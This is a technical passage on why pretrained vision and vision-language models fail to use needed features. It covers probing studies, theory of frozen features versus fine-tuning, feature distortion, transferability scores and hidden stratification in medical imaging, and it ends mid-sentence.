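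Preventing the language model from combining image patches made little difference, so CLIP normally supplies what is needed to identify the part. Preventing both models from combining patches made most parts much harder to identify. But when only CLIP was prevented from doing so, the language model recovered most of the loss by combining the patches itself. A good answer from a vision-language model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder computed the relevant feature, since the encoder may only have preserved the information the language model needed to compute it.

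### Direct readouts that beat the whole model

The whole model often does worse than its encoder, which is surprising if the language model adds so much. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attached each of four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to the same language model through a trained connector, keeping the encoders and the language model frozen. They compared the models' answers with a direct readout of each encoder on six tasks that require no outside knowledge.

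For depth, the direct readout used a small network, trained on photographs with measured distances, to pick the nearer of two objects. For three other tasks, the readout compared the patch token at a marked point in one picture with the tokens at four marked points in another and chose the most similar. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "blank" column shows the CLIP-based model's accuracy when it received the question with a blank picture.

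| Task | CLIP, direct | CLIP with language model | Same, blank | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2 with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Same point after a change of light or viewpoint | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Same part of two objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
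| Same art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

The direct readout was more accurate in every comparison. With the language model attached, accuracy was often about the same for the real image as for a blank one, and the models chose options A to D in similar proportions whether or not they received the real image.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vision-language models. The depth readout was trained for its task, and the point-matching readout received the exact locations to compare, while the language model had to find the marks and letters in the pictures. The language model's weights had also never been adjusted to work with pictures. But accuracy dropped similarly in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder and language model to work together.

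Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurred. Direct readouts still worked on the image tokens after the connector and through most layers of the language model, so the information reached the language model. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task, and on the point-matching tasks it increased the model's attention to the marked points.

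Results on other tasks are more mixed. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at successive stages of several models. In LLaVA-1.5, probes for dog breeds and bird species averaged 92.1 percent accuracy on the encoder's output and 88.0 percent after the connector, but only 30.0 percent on the language model's output. The written answers were 27.3 percent correct. The language model's output apparently contained little of the information, at least in linear form, so better wording of the answer wouldn't have helped much. Accuracy fell less for counting up to four objects, from 93.0 percent in the encoder to 81.0 percent in the answers.

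Spatial relations were the exception. Chandhok and colleagues found that probes on the encoder did poorly, worse than the model's answers, and concluded that these tasks need better encoders. But they averaged the encoder's patch tokens before probing, which discards the order of the patches. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that much of the spatial information lies in that order, so the encoder may be better at spatial relations than these probes indicate.

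### How often the evidence is present but unused

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors are due to each fault. In a *representation failure*, the model has not encoded the visual evidence for the right answer. In a *utilisation failure*, it has encoded the evidence but not used it successfully. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs.

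For each error, they needed to know whether the model's representation supported the right answer. Their probe works as follows:

1. It takes the image tokens that cover the object, at every layer of the language model. These come before the question in the sequence, so they contain only information from the picture.
2. It passes each token through the language model's final layer, which normally chooses the next word. This ranks every word in the vocabulary.
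3. It calculates what share of the competing words rank below the right one. For a yellow car, the competitors are the other colours.
4. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers and decides whether the evidence is present. It learns from the dataset's annotations of which attributes each object has.

A second probe checks whether the model can locate the object, and an error counts as a utilisation failure only if both probes are positive. In testing, the combined probes scored a case with the right object and attribute above a case without them 95 percent of the time for LLaVA and 91 percent for Qwen. They found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

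An imperfect probe could make these figures too high or too low, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors that are utilisation failures. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and m₋ the same share after they add noise to the object. Then

μ ≥ 1 − m/m₋

Representation failures make up 1 − μ of the errors. If the probe gives a negative result on these at least as often as it does on the noisy pictures, then m is at least (1 − μ)m₋, so μ is at least 1 − m/m₋. For LLaVA, m is 15.6 percent, and the reported lower bound of 77.5 percent implies that m₋ is about 69 percent. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0 percent. The upper bound uses pictures with everything except the object blurred. Blurring made the evidence only slightly easier to detect, so the upper bound is not very informative.

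The lower bound depends on the assumption about noisy pictures. If the model recognises a tomato but hasn't encoded its colour, the word "red" may still rank high because tomatoes are usually red, and the probe could wrongly indicate that the colour is encoded. Noise weakens this effect by making the tomato itself harder to recognise. The probe would then give negative results less often on true representation failures than on noisy pictures, and the bound would be too high.

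The results also cover only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and three attributes that often appear in captions. Training on captions encourages an encoder to represent colour, so it would be surprising if colour were usually missing. The proportions could be very different for fastening, which appears in captions less often.

As a further test, the researchers increased the language model's attention to the object, which corrected 25.2 percent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained, so greater attention to the right place often isn't enough. This fits the finding in *Seeing but Not Believing* that language models often attend to the relevant part of a picture even when they answer wrongly.

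### Comparing two pictures

Language models can fail to use image details at different stages. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, studied questions that require comparing two pictures, such as whether two points show the same part of an animal. Each encoder processes the pictures separately, so the language model has to compare them. Zhang placed one probe at the position from which the model produces its answer and used a second readout to compare image tokens at the correct locations. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent, on four-option questions.

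| Task | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Readout of the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact copy of a squiggle | 41 | 64 | 100 |
| Find the same part of another object | 44 | 43 | about 60 |

The perfect score for squiggles is very little evidence about the model, because the copies have identical pixels and a readout given the right locations can match them straight from the encoder's output. The readouts in the experiments by Fu and colleagues also received locations, so the largest gaps there call for caution too. The probe at the answer position is fairer because it uses only what is available where the model answers. It still did about 21 points better than the model after Zhang corrected for the model's preference for certain letters, so the language model had compared the squiggles but its output didn't use the result.

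For parts of objects, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model. The image tokens contained more of the information, but the language model compared them only weakly and the result never reached the answer position. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same two patterns. The gap was almost as large for familiar shapes as for squiggles, so the lack of a name for the object doesn't explain the problem.

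Zhang traced the comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B to 32 *attention heads*, components that let one token take information from others. These heads pass information from the first picture to the second. Shuffling their attention across the first picture lowered accuracy on squiggles by 18 points, while interfering with other sets of heads lowered it by at most 4. On parts of objects, which the model compared poorly, the same shuffling changed accuracy by only about 3 points, so the model was barely using these heads for that task.

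### Remedies for each fault

If the encoder lacks a feature, one remedy is to add a second encoder that has it. Tong and colleagues combined CLIP's features with those of DINOv2. A weighted sum that was three quarters DINOv2 raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5 percent with CLIP alone to 18.7 percent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the two encoders' patch tokens in the sequence avoided this loss and gave 16.7 percent on MMVP. Higher resolution made almost no difference.

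The benefit of adding DINOv2 was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5, which has better training data. Its MMVP score rose only from 24.7 to 28.0 percent, barely above guessing. Tong and colleagues chose the MMVP pairs so that DINOv2 separates every one by a wide margin. If missing features were the main problem, adding DINOv2 should have helped far more. Li and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone and changed how the model chooses words so that the picture has more influence. They got an improvement of about 6 percent, similar to that from mixing encoders.

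Fu and colleagues doubt that adding encoders will help much, because DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of their six tasks when its features were read directly, but on none with a language model attached. But their language model had no training with DINOv2's features, and a better encoder may still help a model that can use it. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the appearance of materials, suggests that newer encoders may be partly why Qwen3-VL does better than LLaVA-1.6, which uses CLIP. The two models also differ in many other ways.

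If the information is in the patch tokens but missing from the summary vector, a new encoder isn't needed. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest giving the readout the question and all the patch tokens with their positions. This matters most for image search and other systems that store one vector per picture, since they compute the vector before anyone asks a question.

If the language model doesn't use the details it receives from the encoder, training on the task is the best-supported remedy. *DepthLM* reports that vision-language models matched specialist models at estimating distances after fine-tuning with text answers and a few labelled points per picture, with no special output network. One obstacle was showing the model which pixel a question referred to, so the researchers marked it in the picture. Task-specific examples may be scarce in ordinary training. Chandhok and colleagues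 found that only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, which may be why its answers used so little of the encoder's information about breeds. Increasing the size of LLaVA-NeXT's language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters also raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, still well below the roughly 90 percent that a probe on the encoder reached in both versions.

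Zhang tested a much narrower fix for the weak comparison between pictures, training only the 32 comparison heads, about 0.02 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, on 2,000 examples. This raised accuracy on parts of objects from 43.0 to 71.2 percent. Most of this gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads, since training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7 percent. Spreading a similar number of trainable weights over every layer gave 79.2 percent. Training the comparison heads also raised accuracy from 78.2 to 93.4 percent on a different task, finding the same point in two photographs of one scene.

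In InternVL3.5-8B, the narrow repair raised accuracy on parts of objects by 25 points but lowered accuracy on exact copies of squiggles from 52.6 to 36.6 percent. For squiggles, the result of the comparison had already reached the answer position. Zhang made that signal two or four times stronger at the layer where the probe found it, but the model's accuracy hardly changed, so the rest of the network apparently doesn't use that signal to produce the answer.

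## How much target data it takes to recover a missing feature

If the representation has no usable feature for fastening, the engineer has to teach the network one with labelled photographs of shirts. How many photographs this takes depends mainly on which layers can change. If the representation is frozen, even an unlimited number may not be enough. If every layer can change, the network can learn the feature, but it may need many labels and may lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

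### A linear network with one feature

Tahir and colleagues calculate exactly how much target data it takes to recover a missing feature in deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of matrices. Such a network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, but its hidden layers still learn features.

Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is β_s·x in the source and β_t·x in the target, where β_s and β_t are vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them. The tasks are identical when θ is 0°, and the source answer doesn't help predict the target answer when θ is 90°. Source data are unlimited. The target has n examples, whose labels contain noise with variance σ².

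Pretraining starts from very small weights. One direction in each layer grows while the others stay near zero, so all the hidden units, even in a network with 500, end up computing multiples of the same feature, β_s·x.

A new last layer can therefore only choose a number b and answer b(β_s·x). To find the error, split the target into a part along the source and a part at right angles to it:

β_t = cos θ β_s + sin θ ν

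For example i, let zᵢ = β_s·xᵢ and wᵢ = ν·xᵢ, which are independent. The label is then

yᵢ = cos θ zᵢ + sin θ wᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise. Least squares gives

b = Σ zᵢyᵢ / Σ zᵢ² = cos θ + Σ zᵢ(sin θ wᵢ + εᵢ) / Σ zᵢ²

The representation doesn't contain wᵢ, so wᵢ acts as extra noise with variance sin²θ. The expected squared error on a new input is the squared distance between bβ_s and β_t, which is (b − cos θ)² + sin²θ. The average of 1/Σzᵢ² is 1/(n − 2), so averaging over target datasets gives

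error with frozen features = sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The second term shrinks quickly because there is only one number to fit. More target data can't reduce the first term, because it comes from the part of the target that the representation lacks. Tahir and colleagues prove that, with many examples, any penalty on large readout weights increases the error.

A network trained from scratch has no floor, but it has to learn all d weights from the target data. With γ = n/d, and both n and d large, its error is

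- 1 − γ + γσ²/(1 − γ) when n is less than d
- σ²/(γ − 1) when n is greater than d

The term 1 − γ is the share of the target that lies in directions no training example covers. The network outputs zero in those directions.

Full fine-tuning also changes the network's answers only in the directions that the examples cover. Elsewhere it keeps the source answer, where a network trained from scratch would answer zero. Keeping the source answer costs ‖β_t − β_s‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, compared with 1 for answering zero, so for n up to d

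fine-tuning error = scratch error + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ)

With more than d examples, the two errors are equal because the data determine every weight regardless of the starting point. The table gives the errors for d = 500 and σ = 0.2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Angle | Target examples | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 100 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
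| 30° | 250 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 60° | 100 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 60° | 250 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 100 | 1.01 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 250 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.54 |

At 60°, frozen features are the best choice with 100 examples and clearly the worst with 250. The extra 150 labels reduce the error of frozen features by only about 0.005. Fine-tuning does exactly as well as training from scratch at this angle, regardless of the number of examples. Pretraining helps at smaller angles and hurts at larger ones. If the source data are limited and noisy, the tasks have to be slightly more alike for fine-tuning to beat training from scratch. With 1,000 source examples and the same noise, the break-even angle falls to about 59°.

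The 90° rows are closest to the button task, but they make fine-tuning look worse than it has to be. In this model, the network starts fine-tuning with its old last layer, so it initially gives answers to the source task, whereas the engineer at the shirt factory would have thrown that layer away.

### The baseline can fail too

According to these formulas, frozen features at 60° do worse than training from scratch between about 130 and 470 examples, better between about 470 and 530, and worse again after that. They briefly do better only because training from scratch gets worse when n is close to d. There, a network trained from scratch can only just fit every label, including the noise, and doing so requires very large weights. At 490 examples its error is about 2, twice the error of always predicting zero.

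Tahir and colleagues find the same apparent benefit at 90°, where the pretrained feature is useless. They removed it in simulations by training the baseline with the best of five weight decay strengths. Under the standard formula for regression with a penalty on squared weights, the best penalty would lower the error from training from scratch on 500 examples to about 0.18, far below the 0.75 with frozen features. The same penalty makes almost no difference at 100 or 250 examples, so those comparisons still hold.

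They also checked the theory on nonlinear networks. The target was the combined output of 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the source was the same function with some of the neurons removed. Pretraining again left a representation that closely matched the source function, and the floor rose with the share of neurons missing from the source. The error of a network trained from scratch fell roughly as n^(−1.18). Setting this error equal to the floor predicted well where transfer starts to hurt, especially for large target datasets.

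### Wider networks and one new neuron

The floor exists because training starts from tiny weights, which leaves nothing but the source feature. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study infinitely wide networks whose random starting weights are of ordinary size. In the linear case with unlimited source data, pretraining strengthens the source direction by an amount χ and leaves the others alone. With noise-free labels and n below d, a new readout on the frozen features then has an error of

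(1 − γ)[1 − cos²θ (1 − 1/(1 + χγ)²)]

The error with pretraining never exceeds 1 − γ, the error from scratch. At 60°, with half as many examples as inputs and χ = 4, pretraining lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.39. At 90°, pretraining doesn't change the error.

Lauditi and colleagues find negative transfer when source data are scarce, because the features then fit chance patterns in the source sample. If pretraining changes the features very strongly, transfer reduces the number of target labels needed only when the target overlaps substantially with the source. Tahir and colleagues report something similar for nonlinear networks. They removed 90 percent of the target's neurons from the source and penalised the network during pretraining for moving its weights away from their random starting values. With the best penalty, frozen features avoided negative transfer, while a network pretrained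 without the penalty transferred badly at nearly every size of target dataset. But they chose the penalty by its results on the target, so an engineer would need target labels to do the same.

Random features are less likely to help the button network. In a linear network they preserve the whole input, so a readout can learn any weighted sum of it, but fastening probably depends on a combination of edges rather than a weighted sum of the input. More source classes may help. In the two-layer theory of Yoo and colleagues, each pair of classes adds a trained direction to the random features, so with more classes, a new distinction is more likely to align with a trained direction. In their experiments on photographs, adding source classes related to the new ones helped the network group new pictures correctly, but adding unrelated classes didn't.

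In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) quantify how much target data it takes to recover a single missing feature. The target is a sum of m + 1 neurons. Pretraining has already found m of them, and the network has one spare neuron with a tiny random weight vector. During fine-tuning, the readout adjusts much faster than the hidden layer, so it is always optimal for the current features.

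Under these conditions, each hidden neuron's weight vector w keeps its length and only changes direction, at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖². The spare neuron's weight vector is very short, so it turns towards the missing feature long before the others have moved noticeably. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to d and doesn't depend on m. The same number isn't enough to learn the target from random weights, because the network would then have to learn all m + 1 neurons instead of only the one that pretraining left out.

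The proof assumes noise-free labels, features at right angles to one another, and d larger than a constant times m². It's unclear what d should be for a real image network. It could be about 150,000, the number of values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, or only a few hundred or a few thousand if the network can build the new feature from that many existing ones, such as detectors for edges and cloth. Even with the smaller d, forty labelled shirts are unlikely to be enough for the network to build a new feature, though they might be plenty if it already has the feature it needs.

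### Which layers to retrain

The engineer can also retrain only some of the layers. Mohamud and Brink tested this with the two-digit pictures, where Bob adapts Alice's left-digit network to read the right digit. Bob's accuracy rose as he retrained more layers, starting from the output and working back. It rose most when the digits were unrelated. It rose much less when the right digit usually matched the left, because Alice's later layers were already useful to him.

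They suggest that Bob could use the pattern in reverse. If accuracy drops sharply when he retrains only the last layers, his task probably has little in common with Alice's. This is plausible, but Bob drew a fresh sample of 60,000 pictures in each of ten rounds of training, so he had little reason to worry about memorising them. With few labels, the pattern would be misleading, because retraining more layers can lower accuracy even when the tasks are unrelated.

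Schott and Flek (2026), in *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics*, also varied the number of target examples. Physicists train networks on simulated particle collisions, and a detailed simulation of a detector takes far more computing time than a rough one. Schott and Flek pretrained networks on a rough simulation of the ATLAS detector at CERN, then adapted them either to a rough simulation of another detector, CMS, or to a detailed simulation of ATLAS that also modelled the underlying physics differently. They compared retraining every layer, retraining only the later layers, and training from scratch.

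On the detailed simulation, pretrained networks with frozen early layers did worse than networks trained from scratch at telling pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons and at telling whether a quark or a gluon had produced a spray of particles. Pretrained networks with all layers retrained did better than both, and they matched training from scratch with only about half as many target examples.

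Frozen layers worked better when the target was the other rough simulation. On the quark–gluon task, they gave the best results when examples were very scarce but stopped improving as the dataset grew, while full retraining kept improving. One would expect this if the frozen features impose a minimum error that more data can't reduce.

Schott and Flek conclude that freezing suits small changes between source and target and fails for large ones. Their third task, estimating the energy carried away by particles that the detector can't see, doesn't fit this conclusion. Frozen layers did worse than training from scratch on that task when the target simulation was similar to the source and better when it was very different, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

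A poor result with frozen layers also doesn't prove that they lost information. In the top-quark task, the frozen first layer computed 64 numbers from only 12 inputs, so it probably preserved nearly everything, but in a form that the later layers couldn't use well. In all three tasks, the target question was the same as the source question, so the study tests how well features work when the inputs change. Learning a distinction that the source labels ignored might well take more data.

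### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning usually gives the best accuracy on new examples of the kind used for fine-tuning. But in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on other kinds of examples, even when the pretrained features were good.

They explain this with a two-layer linear network f(x) = vᵀBx, where B computes the features and v is the readout. Each training example x changes B by an amount proportional to

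v · (error) · xᵀ

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so training doesn't change the features of u. It does change the features of the training inputs, and the readout adapts to those changed features.

A small example shows the damage. Let the right answer be x₁ + x₂, and suppose pretraining supplies exactly this sum as a feature. In every fine-tuning example x₂ happens to be 0. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 1 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning instead trains

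f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and the new readout v starting at 0. Since x₂ is always 0, b₂ never changes. The other two weights grow together so that b₁² − v² stays equal to 1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. This happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, so the final network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It is right on every fine-tuning example and wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

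The remedy is to fit the readout first with the features frozen, then fine-tune every layer. In the example, v is already 1 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this on six fine-tuning datasets and ten test sets that differ from them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Readout first, then all layers |
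|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fine-tuning, average | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Different kind, average | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Photographs and paintings, after fine-tuning on sketches | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, almost the same as the fine-tuning data | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Satellite pictures, same continent | 49.1 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| Satellite pictures, other continents | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |

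Stopping fine-tuning early didn't make it as accurate as linear probing on shifted test pictures. Even when Kumar and colleagues used those pictures to decide when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3 percent accuracy and linear probing 67.1 percent.

In the linear model, fine-tuning leaves some features unchanged, but the measured distortion was much less one-sided. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of picture by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. Unequal movement may therefore be only part of the reason why ordinary fine-tuning does badly. The remedy of fitting the readout first reduced both figures to about 0.001.

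Staying close to the pretrained features helps only if they are good. On satellite pictures from the same continent, the linear probe did poorly, and fitting the readout before fine-tuning scored nearly five points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features weren't good enough for this task. Boursier and Flammarion also found that, in their setting, a readout fitted in advance compensates for a missing feature by giving the existing features the wrong weights, and fine-tuning from there doesn't reach the exact solution.

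*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) supports the remedy in a setting where many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and each then adapts it to its own. Fitting the readout first reduced distortion and consistently worked better than the other adaptation methods tested. Another common approach is to penalise the fine-tuned weights for moving away from the pretrained ones. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that this doesn't reliably preserve accuracy on shifted data across different network designs, so closeness in weights isn't a dependable substitute for keeping the right features.

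Pretrained features should change, rather than be preserved, if they track the hospital more than the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models for microscope images of tissue. Before fine-tuning, one model's representation grouped the images largely by the medical centre they came from. Fine-tuning improved every tested model's overall ranking on a set of measures that included robustness to differences between centres, and eight of the ten most robust models were fine-tuned.

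### Comparing a probe, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Suppose the shirt factory has 500 labelled photographs. The engineer can fit a linear probe, fine-tune the whole network and train a copy from scratch, each on 60, 120, 240 and 480 of them. How the three scores change with the number of labels is more informative than any single score.

If the probe does nearly as well as fine-tuning, the representation already contains a usable feature for fastening, and the factory can probably stop there. A poor probe score is harder to interpret, because a probe on a typical image network has about 2,000 weights and may still be improving at 480 labels, whereas the linear network had only one number to fit. The factory can check by training a second probe on the same photographs to predict something the network very likely represents, such as sleeve length. If that probe succeeds and the one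 for fastening doesn't, a shortage of labels is a less likely explanation, though the network could represent fastening more faintly.

The best sign of a missing feature is that a probe stops improving with more target data while a network trained from scratch overtakes it. Even then, earlier layers are worth probing before collecting more photographs.

When fine-tuning does much better than the probe, it has either learned the feature from the target labels or recovered it from an earlier layer. Retraining one more layer at a time can help show where the improvement comes from. On ordinary classification tasks, fine-tuning needs few labels to beat linear probing. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith and others in which it did so on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

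The gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch measures how useful pretraining was as a starting point, not whether it supplied the feature. Boursier and Flammarion's network benefits from pretraining even though the feature was absent. The two scores can also be equal when labels are plentiful, even if the source task was closely related. In the linear model they are equal at every angle once there are more than d examples, so only the scores with few labels are informative about the source. The engineer also has to tune the scratch network's weight decay, or its failures will make pretraining look better than it is.

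Finally, the factory should keep some photographs of a different kind, such as raincoats, out of training. If fine-tuning does better on shirts but the probe does better on raincoats, fine-tuning has probably distorted a feature that was already there, and fitting the readout first is the obvious thing to try. If the probe does poorly on both, there was probably little of the feature to protect, and more varied labelled photographs are likely to help more than a gentler way of fine-tuning.

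## Whether the decisive feature can be found before deployment

Comparing a probe with fine-tuning and training from scratch takes several hundred labelled shirts. Before paying for them, the factory may want to know whether a pretrained network is worth trying. After the comparison, it may want to know whether a network that did well on those shirts will fail on others. Several methods help answer one question or the other, and the more a method can find, the more information about the target it usually needs.

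### Distances between datasets

Tahir and colleagues prove that transfer does not necessarily get worse as the target differs more from the source, even when the distance between them takes into account both inputs and labels.

Suppose both tasks have the same inputs, the source label is f(x) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and the target label is g(x) plus noise of the same kind. A common measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, the average logarithm of how much more probable a source example is under the source than under the target. For a single input x, it is

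E[(y − g(x))² − (y − f(x))²] / 2σ² = (f(x) − g(x))² / 2σ²

because y is f(x) plus noise, and the noise adds the same amount to both squares. Averaging over inputs gives

D = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / 2σ²

Now let the target function be g = −αf for some positive number α. Then D = (1 + α)² E[f(x)²] / 2σ², which grows without limit as α grows. But a network that has learned the source already computes f, so a new readout only has to multiply it by −α. The two datasets can therefore be arbitrarily far apart, as measured by D, even when the frozen features are sufficient to compute the target exactly.

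The same example works for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is at least as large as the difference in the average size of the labels, and that difference also grows with α. Tahir and colleagues include a third measure, the Dudley metric, in their theorem, but this can't be right because the Dudley metric never exceeds 2.

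In their linear network, D is (1 − cos θ)/σ², where θ is the angle between the source and target functions. By this measure, a reversed target (θ = 180°) is twice as far from the source as an unrelated one (θ = 90°). Yet with σ = 0.2 and 100 target examples, the reversed target is far easier to learn from frozen features.

| Target | D | Error with frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the source (90°) | 25 | 1.01 |
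| Source with the sign reversed (180°) | 50 | 0.0004 |

The reversed target is like the British light switch. In this model, D tracks the error of full fine-tuning when target examples are scarce, but only because fine-tuning starts from the old readout, which an engineer would normally discard.

### Scores for choosing a pretrained network

*Transferability scores* take the pretrained network into account as well as the data. They avoid the cost of training on the target, but the best-known ones need target labels. LEEP, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the network's old outputs:

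1. Run each target photograph x through the network and record the probability p_z(x) that it gives to each source category z.
2. Estimate P(y|z), how often each target label y goes with category z, counting each photograph in proportion to p_z(x).
3. Predict the target label of each photograph by combining the two, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the right label:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) p_z(xᵢ)

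Suppose half of the target shirts are fastened. The network gives every fastened shirt a probability of 0.8 for "shirt" and 0.2 for "jacket", and every open shirt 0.6 and 0.4. Then P(fastened|shirt) is 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and P(fastened|jacket) is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. For a fastened shirt, the combined prediction gives the right label a probability of 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.52, and the result for an open shirt is the same. LEEP is therefore −0.65, hardly better than the −0.69 from guessing.

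Yet a readout could classify every one of these shirts correctly by checking whether the probability of "shirt" is above 0.7. So a low LEEP score is weak evidence that a feature is missing, even from the network's output.

LogME, which Kaichao You and colleagues proposed in 2021, would do better here. It measures how probable the target labels are under a linear readout of the features, averaged over possible readout weights. This makes it a quick substitute for a linear probe, but it misses the same problems. Neither score can reveal a problem that doesn't occur in the labelled examples used to calculate it.

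### Models that agree on the source and disagree on the target

When source data are underspecified, a single trained network gives no hint of the other rules it could have learned. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a way to find some of these rules with unlabelled target data. They train one network with two or more readouts, called *heads*. Every head has to predict the source labels, but training also penalises the heads for giving related answers on the target. For two heads with answers a and b, the penalty is their mutual information:

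I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

In the earlier example of the two customers, "fastened" and "worn" fit the source equally well. If both heads learn the rule "fastened", they always agree, and I is log 2, or 0.69. If one learns "fastened" and the other "worn", all four pairs of answers are equally common on the target, so I is 0. Both pairs of heads are perfect on the source, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the second pair.

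Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well. A head might recognise the target photographs by their lighting and output the opposite of "fastened" for all of them. It would disagree with the first head every time but depend on the same feature, and the value of I would still be 0.69.

The engineer then labels the target photographs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. Labelling photographs at random is less efficient. If the heads disagreed on only 1 percent of target photographs, a random sample of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of them.

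Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of waterbirds in which every source bird has the matching background. Training two heads to disagree, then using 16 target labels to choose between them, gave 82.4 percent accuracy in the worst group. Choosing between two separately trained networks gave only 36.0 percent, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. The method also did better with 4 target labels than last-layer retraining did with 128, although it had the advantage of using unlabelled target pictures.

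The penalty can also make the network learn a feature that ordinary training neglects. In the source data, Lee and colleagues paired each handwritten 0 with a car and each 1 with a truck. The target data mixed digits and vehicles freely, and the labels depended on the vehicle. Ordinary training did no better than guessing on the target, as expected from the domino experiments, while their method scored above 75 percent. The second head had to use the vehicles to fit the source data without copying the first head.

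Results on ordinary benchmarks were less consistent. When the researchers used group labels to tune each method's settings, this method nearly matched the best alternative on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy of 85.6 percent against 86.7 percent. On CelebA it reached 55.0 percent against 81.1 percent.

The method can't find a feature that doesn't help with the source task. As Lee and colleagues point out, the heads won't differ usefully if only one function fits the source labels. In a network that names objects, a head that answered by type of fastening would get the names wrong, so training would never produce it. Even when the source is ambiguous, two heads reveal at most two rules, and those might concern collars and sleeves when the target depends on buttons. More heads help in simple cases. In a version of the square example, 20 linear heads together covered the whole range of straight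 boundaries that fit the source.

### Labels that merge different cases

Someone who knows the field can suggest distinctions to test that neither the labels nor the model would reveal. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for the problem that arises when a medical label covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one of them, but its average performance hides the failure.

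Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing one network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled which test images showed a drain and compared the network's AUC on the two groups. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The patients without a drain matter most, because they are untreated and may be in danger.

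If both groups are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is just a weighted average:

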